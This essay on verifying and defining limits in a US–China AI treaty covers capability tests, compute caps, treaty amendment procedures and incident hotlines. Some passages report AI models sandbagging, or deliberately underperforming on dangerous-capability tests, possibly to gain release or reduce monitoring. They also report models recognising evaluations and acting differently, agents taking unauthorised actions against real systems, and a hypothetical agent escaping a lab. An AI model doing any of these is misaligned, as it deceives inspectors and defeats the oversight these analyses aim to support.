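To check compliance with the capability treaty, inspectors would have to use the model itself, with its safeguards off and with good tools, because a thief or a government could use it that way. Each side would then learn how well the other's best model breaks into networks, which is a military secret. A developer that saw the test questions in advance could train its model to fail them, but a government would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors run secret tests on its best model.

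The capability treaty would also have to deal with models that nobody declares. A model is a file, so satellites can't photograph it as they can a data centre. Inspectors would have to look for the chips that trained the model or were running it, so the capability treaty would need many of the same verification measures as the compute treaty.

Even when the inspectors have the right model, a test tells them what it did on that occasion. Suppose it fails to break into a practice network 100 times in a row. Its true success rate could still be 3%, because a model with that rate would fail every time in about one set of 100 attempts in twenty:

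0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Someone who made another 100 attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attacker uses the model exactly as the inspectors did. The same model may do better with clearer instructions, better tools or more time, and further training can improve it a great deal, as it did for OpenAI's reasoning models.

Failed tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, however many there are, though a single success proves that it has one. Russia had a similar difficulty with the 9M729 missile, because displaying it could not show that it was unable to fly further than 480 kilometres. A treaty could instead require a fixed amount of testing, such as a month's work by a team of specialists with a set budget, and permit the model if the team did not find the ability. Both governments could check that the work was done, but they would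 have to accept that a later team might find the ability.

A developer may also want its model to fail a test of dangerous abilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's latest risk assessment considers "sandbagging", in which a model temporarily does worse on such a test. A person could tell the model to do this, or the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

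START I addressed part of this problem by banning tests of a new missile with a light load to make it seem weaker. But a missile can't underperform unless its engineers arrange it, whereas a model might do so without its own government knowing. Inspectors could check for deliberate underperformance by training a copy of the model a little further on similar tasks. If its score jumped after a few examples, it probably had the ability already. Inspectors would need access to the model's parameters, which is the access a developer would least want to give a foreign government.

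### What it means when a model suspects a test

A model can behave differently in tests only if it recognises them. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which gives evidence that models often suspect they are being tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

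In an alignment evaluation, testers put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and observe what it does. If the model identifies the situation as a probable test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere, so the 96% figure is a problem for these evaluations.

The figure is much weaker evidence about capability tests. A model asked to solve a hundred hacking problems can easily tell that it is being tested, and students usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam. Awareness makes the result misleading only if the model, or whoever trained it, also has a reason to want a low score. The figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 did worse on purpose, or even that it concluded it was being tested, since it may have considered the possibility without believing it.

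The figure also doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real work. To measure that, researchers would have to know how often it suspects a test when doing real work. If it did so in 90% of ordinary jobs, its suspicion would be nearly useless for telling the two apart, but if it did so in only 2%, it could behave differently for inspectors than for everyone else.

For a treaty, the figure matters mainly because it makes it harder to rule out that a model failed a test on purpose. Inspectors could rule this out if the model did not know it was being tested, but if it usually suspects a test, they need other evidence. One source is the reasoning text that a model writes as it works, which may mention the test or a plan to do badly. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, reports that many of the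 properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### METR inside Anthropic

Inspectors would learn more if they could talk to a company's staff and see its data. METR did this at Anthropic, with the company's permission, for a 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up research there.

In METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic shared internal documents, staff surveys, test scores for unreleased models, and figures on AI agent spending and on training compute and efficiency. METR interviewed about 15 key employees, but the interviews excluded some especially sensitive subjects. It also met often with two researchers who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring the speed-up. In a few cases Anthropic held back information it considered too sensitive.

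This access let METR check the company's public statements against private evidence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have established either point from published material.

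The investigation also shows how a partial inspection can mislead. METR saw no major bottleneck that would slow Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. An inspector who stopped after the first set of documents might have confidently reported a wrong conclusion.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out that readers of METR's report have to take much of it on trust. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and that its findings depended on the redacted material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions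 make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a shallower review, based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had less to remove from it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. Two reviews are too few to prove anything, but the contrast fits Daley's argument that the evidence that gives the most assurance is also what a developer most wants to protect.

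METR now has firmer access rights at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Treaty drafters could give inspectors the same right to object, so that they can warn that something important is missing without revealing it.

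The rest of the arrangement is harder to copy in a treaty. Anthropic chose its inspector and could have refused inspection, and some experts already worry about the independence of evaluators that companies select. In a treaty with China, a rival government would read the report, and McCandlish's roadmap is exactly the kind of information it would want. The two governments could instead let a joint body see everything and report only whether each side had kept to the limit. They would then have to trust that body as much as readers now have to trust METR.

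### The case against signing anything with China

Some American analysts think none of this matters because China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that equal rules would bind the two countries unequally. They say American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party, which stands above the courts, would make sure that Chinese laboratories ignored the limits. They also argue that China would gain from anything that slowed the United States down, because China is behind in AI models and hardware.

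They add that AI has no separate military version for an inspector to count. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no visible change in anyone's inventory. And governments already struggle to control the hardware. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a review by Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, without any treaty. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains the argument about verification, from ideas that came out of a conversation with one of them.)

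R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* is more supportive of diplomacy but reaches a similar conclusion about treaties. It supports crisis hotlines and regular talks but opposes binding limits because AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". As warnings, it cites Japan, which left the naval treaties in the 1930s after its rivals had spent years designing their fleets to comply, and the Soviet Union, which secretly built germ weapons while others kept to the Biological Weapons Convention.

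The sceptics are right that a treaty cannot rely on Chinese courts, or on a model's purpose, since one model has thousands of uses. Proposals like MIRI's try to avoid both problems by counting chips and operations, whatever the model is for, and putting inspectors from both countries at each site. The history is also less damaging to the case for a treaty than R Street suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet weapons programme is weak evidence about treaties that do. Japan gave two years' notice before it left the naval treaty system.

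Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying China advanced chips, requires the United States to know where the chips go, and a compute treaty needs much the same information. If smuggling is so easy that a treaty would fail, it will also undermine the export controls. Dodge and Hochberg concede that governments do not enforce the controls nearly well enough today.

Finke offers a different reason to expect compliance. He assumes that neither side could switch off the other's data centres, and that a great power would keep its word mainly to protect its reputation, especially if it still gained from trade. Concern for reputation may deter open violations, but it does little to deter secret ones, because a government loses its reputation only if it is caught.

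The dispute therefore depends on the chips that nobody can account for. A million chips as fast as the H100, gathered in one place, could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. Nobody has shown that China has such a reserve, and it would be very hard to hide. But until inspectors can narrow the uncertainty, the sceptics have a reasonable case against a strict cap. By Finke's figure, American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead if it obeyed a cap while China hid a violation for longer than that. It would risk much less under the weaker agreement Daley has in mind, in which both countries declare their large training runs before carrying them out.

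## Can states agree on a definition and keep it current?

Even if American and Chinese inspectors could check a limit on AI perfectly, their governments would first have to agree on what it covers, and agree again whenever the technology outgrew the definition. Drafters usually prepare for this by putting lists and numbers in a technical annex with its own, easier amendment procedure. Scher and colleagues kept the numbers in the main text of MIRI's draft to make it more concrete, but they think a real agreement might settle such details separately, as governments did with inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

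### How existing treaties change their lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard to amend. More than half of all parties must vote for an amendment, none may vote against it, and every government that voted for it must then ratify it. The general purpose criterion is in the main text, so a single party can block any amendment that would weaken it.

Article XV of the convention provides a faster route for technical changes to the annexes, including the schedules of chemicals. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to assess the consequences. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, must make a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal's arrival. If the council recommends the change, the parties have another 90 days to object. If none does, the change takes effect for everyone 180 days later, so the whole process can take about

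90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days

An objection sends the proposal to the next conference of the parties, which can pass it by a two-thirds vote. No party can opt out of the result.

The Western proposal to list the Novichoks took about twenty months from submission to entry into force. Its sponsors submitted it in October 2018, seven months after the Salisbury poisoning, and the council recommended it in January 2019. After an objection, it went to the conference, which adopted it that November, and it took effect in June 2020.

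AI companies release several generations of models in that time. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 and followed it with GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 by December 2025. If a government had proposed a new threshold on the day o1 appeared, and the proposal had moved at the pace of the Novichok listing, the threshold would have taken effect in May 2026. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, then over twenty months it falls by a factor of

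6^(20/12) ≈ 20

An ability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when the government made its proposal would need about 5 × 10²³ FLOP when the new limit began to apply. If the yearly gain were threefold, it would need about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The delay did limited damage in the chemical case because the general purpose criterion already banned Novichok weapons. A compute limit without a broader prohibition would leave dangerous training runs legal for the whole twenty months.

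The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a quicker procedure. Its parties can tighten the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers through an "adjustment". A government must circulate its proposal six months before the parties meet. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can, as a last resort, adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. It binds every party, even those that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies them. In September 2007 the parties used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, by about ten years. The adjustment took effect in May 2008, less than eight months later.

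The parties to the Montreal Protocol need an amendment to add a new group of chemicals, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. They adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons, in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019. China joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022.

An AI treaty could use the same division. Lowering a limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would be an adjustment, while adding a limit on pretraining loss or on the computation used to run models would be an amendment. But the quick adjustment procedure works only while the original measure remains the right one. If reinforcement learning or some other method makes training compute a poor guide to danger, the parties would need the slow amendment procedure when the technology was changing fastest.

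Export-control groups are slower to correct a mistake because every member has to agree. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to narrow the 2013 controls that had alarmed security researchers. Russia is a member, and agreement has been harder to reach since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several others adopted similar controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for the rest of the group. They could do this because each member applies the lists through its own law. But exporters in countries outside this smaller group could still sell the same items.

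Some treaties let countries formally opt out of changes. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits by a three-quarters vote, but a government that objects in time is not bound. Norway objected when the commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, and Norway resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Opt-outs make it easier to pass a change, but the countries most likely to use them are the ones whose behaviour the others want to change. A lower compute limit would achieve almost nothing if only the countries without large AI companies accepted it.

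| Procedure | Approval needed | Example | Can one state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons schedules | No objections, or a two-thirds vote | 20 months for the Novichoks | No |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups | 8 months in 2007–08 | No |
| Montreal Protocol amendment | Two-thirds vote, then ratification | 27 months for Kigali to enter into force | Yes, by not ratifying |
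| Wassenaar lists | Every member | 4 years to narrow the software controls | Yes, by blocking the change |
| Whaling limits | Three-quarters vote | Commercial whaling ban of 1982 | Yes, by objecting |

The Montreal adjustment is the best model, but its voting rule would work differently for AI. A comparable rule might require a majority of the countries that host the leading developers and a majority of the rest. The first group currently consists of the United States and China, so a majority would require both, and each would have a veto.

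### Letting a technical body move the threshold

MIRI's draft treaty openly gives both countries that veto, but it lets the director-general of a new technical body act before they vote. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of banned research. The change would expire after thirty days unless an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, approved it.

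Suppose that on 1 March the body's testers find that a model trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The director-general cuts the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. If China or the United States withholds approval, the limit returns to 10²⁴ at the end of the month, and by then everyone may know roughly how much computation the dangerous model took. The change could end sooner, because a separate clause lets each council member veto the body's decisions, apparently at any time. The council appoints the director-general for a four-year term and can recall them.

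The drafters wanted a change to need the agreement of as few governments as possible, so that the treaty could respond quickly. This is sensible, given how long the Novichok listing took. But parties outside the council would have no vote, although the council could invite some of them to its discussions. France or India would be bound by a limit that two other governments had set and could tighten later. They would have accepted the procedure when they joined, but not any particular limit. Governments have accepted being bound in this way under the Montreal Protocol, but there developing countries can block an adjustment if a majority of them vote against it. They would have no such protection under MIRI's draft.

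Domestic courts may also refuse to enforce changes that the parties to a treaty agree at their meetings. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed in this way to limit exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An environmental group argued that these limits bound the American government, but in 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to enforce them as federal law, partly because that would have raised doubts about whether the Constitution allows an international body to make American law. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the thresholds into a statute or letting an American agency adopt each change, but changes would then have to wait for Congress or the agency to act.

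The present US administration opposes new global governance structures for AI in general. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Two days earlier, twenty-two leaders had proposed an institution that would convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. That institution would have far less power than MIRI's technical body, but Kratsios's objection covers it too.

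Governments are more willing to delegate such decisions to their own officials, as the EU does with its compute threshold. In the United States, an order from June 2026 assigns the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury the task of defining a frontier model. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that they are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to classify new models. Developers in the voluntary scheme can ask in advance whether a model is likely to count as a frontier model. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train models to score just below the threshold, but a secret benchmark would be useless in a treaty, because China could not check whether the Americans were applying it honestly to their own models.

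Governments could avoid much of the argument about delegation by agreeing on changes in advance. The original Montreal Protocol did this for chlorofluorocarbons, with a freeze followed by cuts of 20% and then 50% on fixed dates. An AI treaty could start with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and divide it by three every year. Every government would know what it was accepting when it signed. But no one knows the right rate. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell sixfold a year, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. A schedule would still work better than a fixed number, and the parties would need the faster procedures only when progress departed from the forecast.

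### Fifty-two definitions

Agreeing on a first definition would be harder if governments' existing definitions differ widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared laws, guidance and strategies from places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies sell and use frontier models. The sample includes the European Union, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. The paper found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a related class, such as generative AI, in seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions.

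Of the 101 documents in the study, 59 (58%) contain provisions on general-purpose AI but never define it. A non-binding strategy paper can manage without an exact definition, but 15 of the 20 documents that are binding law also lack one. Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions define general-purpose AI most precisely where precision has the least legal effect.

The definitions describe different things. Just over two thirds do not mention the ability to perform many kinds of task, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Eighteen define generative AI only by its output, such as text or images. Half clearly describe a model and four describe a system, while others mix the two or refer only to "AI" or "technology". This matters because a duty on a model falls on its developer, while a duty on a system can fall on a business that builds a product around someone else's model.

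The seventeen jurisdictions agree to some extent on method. To decide whether a system is covered, fifteen of them compare it with a written description or look at the kind of content it produces. Only the European Union and South Korea also use a numerical threshold and let officials designate particular models. Under a treaty with a compute threshold, most of these governments would therefore have to define AI in a way they have not used at home. They might not mind, since a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would apply to few if any of their own companies.

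The researchers chose the study's twenty jurisdictions deliberately and did not claim they are representative. They also built their tests partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU's definitions unsurprisingly come out as the most complete. The study leaves out military rules, as well as the United States and China, whose agreement matters most.

States have agreed on a definition of AI in one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The definition, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers AI systems in general, so it would not help identify the most capable ones. The convention exempts national security activities and gives each government some choice over how to apply it to private companies. Its drafters could use a very broad definition because the duties attached to it are flexible.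 This would have been harder if the convention had banned everything that met the definition.

In the same study, existing prohibitions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Governments that cannot yet agree on which abilities are dangerous may therefore find it easier to agree on which uses to ban.

### "Super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" on websites and in reports and other official communications. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

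The order renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" without changing what the term covers. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the new term takes its meaning from an existing statute, which defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. This wording matches the definition the OECD adopted in 2019. The OECD has since revised its definition, and the Council of Europe used the revised version in its convention. The US definition of super intelligence is therefore close in wording to the convention's definition of an artificial intelligence system.

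In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human intelligence, as IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes. American politicians use the word both in this sense and more broadly. The day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as one type of AI. If a court applied the executive order's definition to that ban, the ban would outlaw ordinary chatbots, including the one on America.gov, the government portal that Trump launched the day he signed the order. MIRI's draft treaty uses the same word for an AI that could destroy humanity.

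The order may yet lead to a new definition. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios had 60 days to submit proposed legislation defining super intelligence, and had to assess whether that definition should modify or replace the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal had become public by early December, though he may have submitted one privately. On 29 November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). The commission did not immediately explain what it planned.

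Few people have adopted the term so far. A Washington Post analysis, reported by IBTimes UK, found it in only about one in twelve posts about AI by Republican politicians. IBTimes UK also reported that the share of businesses telling the Census Bureau they did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the autumn. The bureau had changed its questionnaire to say "super intelligence", but nobody has shown that the new wording caused the rise.

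China responded politely but did not adopt the new name. Trump said that President Xi Jinping seemed to like the name when they met in Washington that week. China neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. On 26 September a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term and that the parties could "seek consensus in light of how the process may evolve", as translated in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

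This difference could cause trouble in a treaty whose English text limits "super intelligence" and whose Chinese text uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, both texts would normally carry equal authority, and an interpreter would presume that the two terms mean the same thing. But the English term could cover all AI or almost none, depending on whether the interpreter followed the executive order or common usage. A one-sentence definition in the treaty could solve this problem, if the two governments agreed on one.

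### Reporting an undefined incident

At the Washington summit, China and the United States agreed to create a communication channel for AI-related incidents, but they have not published a definition of an incident. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next round of talks was due in November, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*.

The word could cover very different events. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, on which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. One government might think each deserved a call, while another would wait until somebody was hurt. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which Schwab and colleagues used, is closer to the second view because it requires actual harm, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of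 critical infrastructure or a serious violation of human rights. An agent that escaped a laboratory in Beijing and was caught before it did any damage would not count, although American officials would want to hear about it.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about certain nuclear accidents, which they defined by their possible consequences. A government had to report an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident if it involved a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could write a similar clause for an AI agent that is outside its developer's control and whose actions could be mistaken for a deliberate attack by the other state. The clause would cover the most dangerous misunderstandings without requiring either side to report every embarrassing failure.

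A hotline can probably start without a definition of "incident", since an unnecessary call does little harm. The lack of a definition will matter more if one government hides an event and later claims that it was not an incident, because the other government would have no agreed text to cite.

### China's draft list of controlled technologies

China's proposed export rules are more specific than the American definition of superintelligence. On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt.

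The draft also treats the same model differently depending on how it is supplied. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreign customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. This distinction makes sense for controls meant to stop the technology itself from leaving the country. It would make little sense in a treaty against misuse, because a terrorist might get the same help from the model either way.

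The American statutory definition makes no such distinction. It describes what a system does in such general terms that a weather-forecasting model and the most capable agent both qualify. Negotiators who started from the two texts would have a Chinese list of technologies to argue over one at a time and an American definition that covers almost everything. China's list would be easier for a customs officer to apply but would need constant revision. China can revise the list on its own, as the United States did with its supercomputer threshold, but it would lose that freedom if the list became part of a treaty.

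### Agreeing on vague words

Negotiators often leave a term vague because they would otherwise have no agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon, and this has caused little trouble because governments share an understanding of what one is. Leaders could endorse the term "frontier AI" in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration partly because it did not oblige them to do anything specific. Vague wording can also give governments time to learn. A numerical definition written in 2023 would probably not have accounted for reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024.

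The drawback is that governments may have the same argument later, when they have more at stake. The Reagan administration reopened the definition of a missile defence thirteen years after the ABM Treaty, while it was planning a large programme that depended on that definition. In AI, companies will have more models and data centres to protect with each year of delay, and a government whose companies are ahead will resist any definition that covers them.

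The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, shows how long a postponed definition can take. In 1998 its negotiators agreed that the court should be able to try the crime of aggression but could not agree on how to define it. They named the crime in the treaty but barred the court from trying anyone for it until the parties had defined it. The parties adopted a definition in 2010, and the court could not use it until 2018. The compromise saved the treaty and let the court prosecute genocide and war crimes in the meantime. But if an AI treaty banned superintelligence and the ban could not be enforced until the parties had defined the term, companies could spend those years building it.

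Postponing a definition is much safer if the treaty sets a deadline and specifies what happens if the parties miss it. MIRI's presumption about unauthorised training has a similar effect, because the limits apply from the start, even while the parties argue about what superintelligence means. If no limit applied until everyone agreed on the definition, the treaty would reward whichever government was most willing to prolong the negotiations.

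Governments can also reach agreements without defining the most contested term. UN members have been negotiating a comprehensive convention on terrorism since 2000 and still disagree about who counts as a terrorist, especially in struggles against foreign occupation. But they have banned aircraft hijacking, hostage-taking and terrorist bombings in separate treaties, because negotiators could describe each of those acts without agreeing on a general definition of terrorism.
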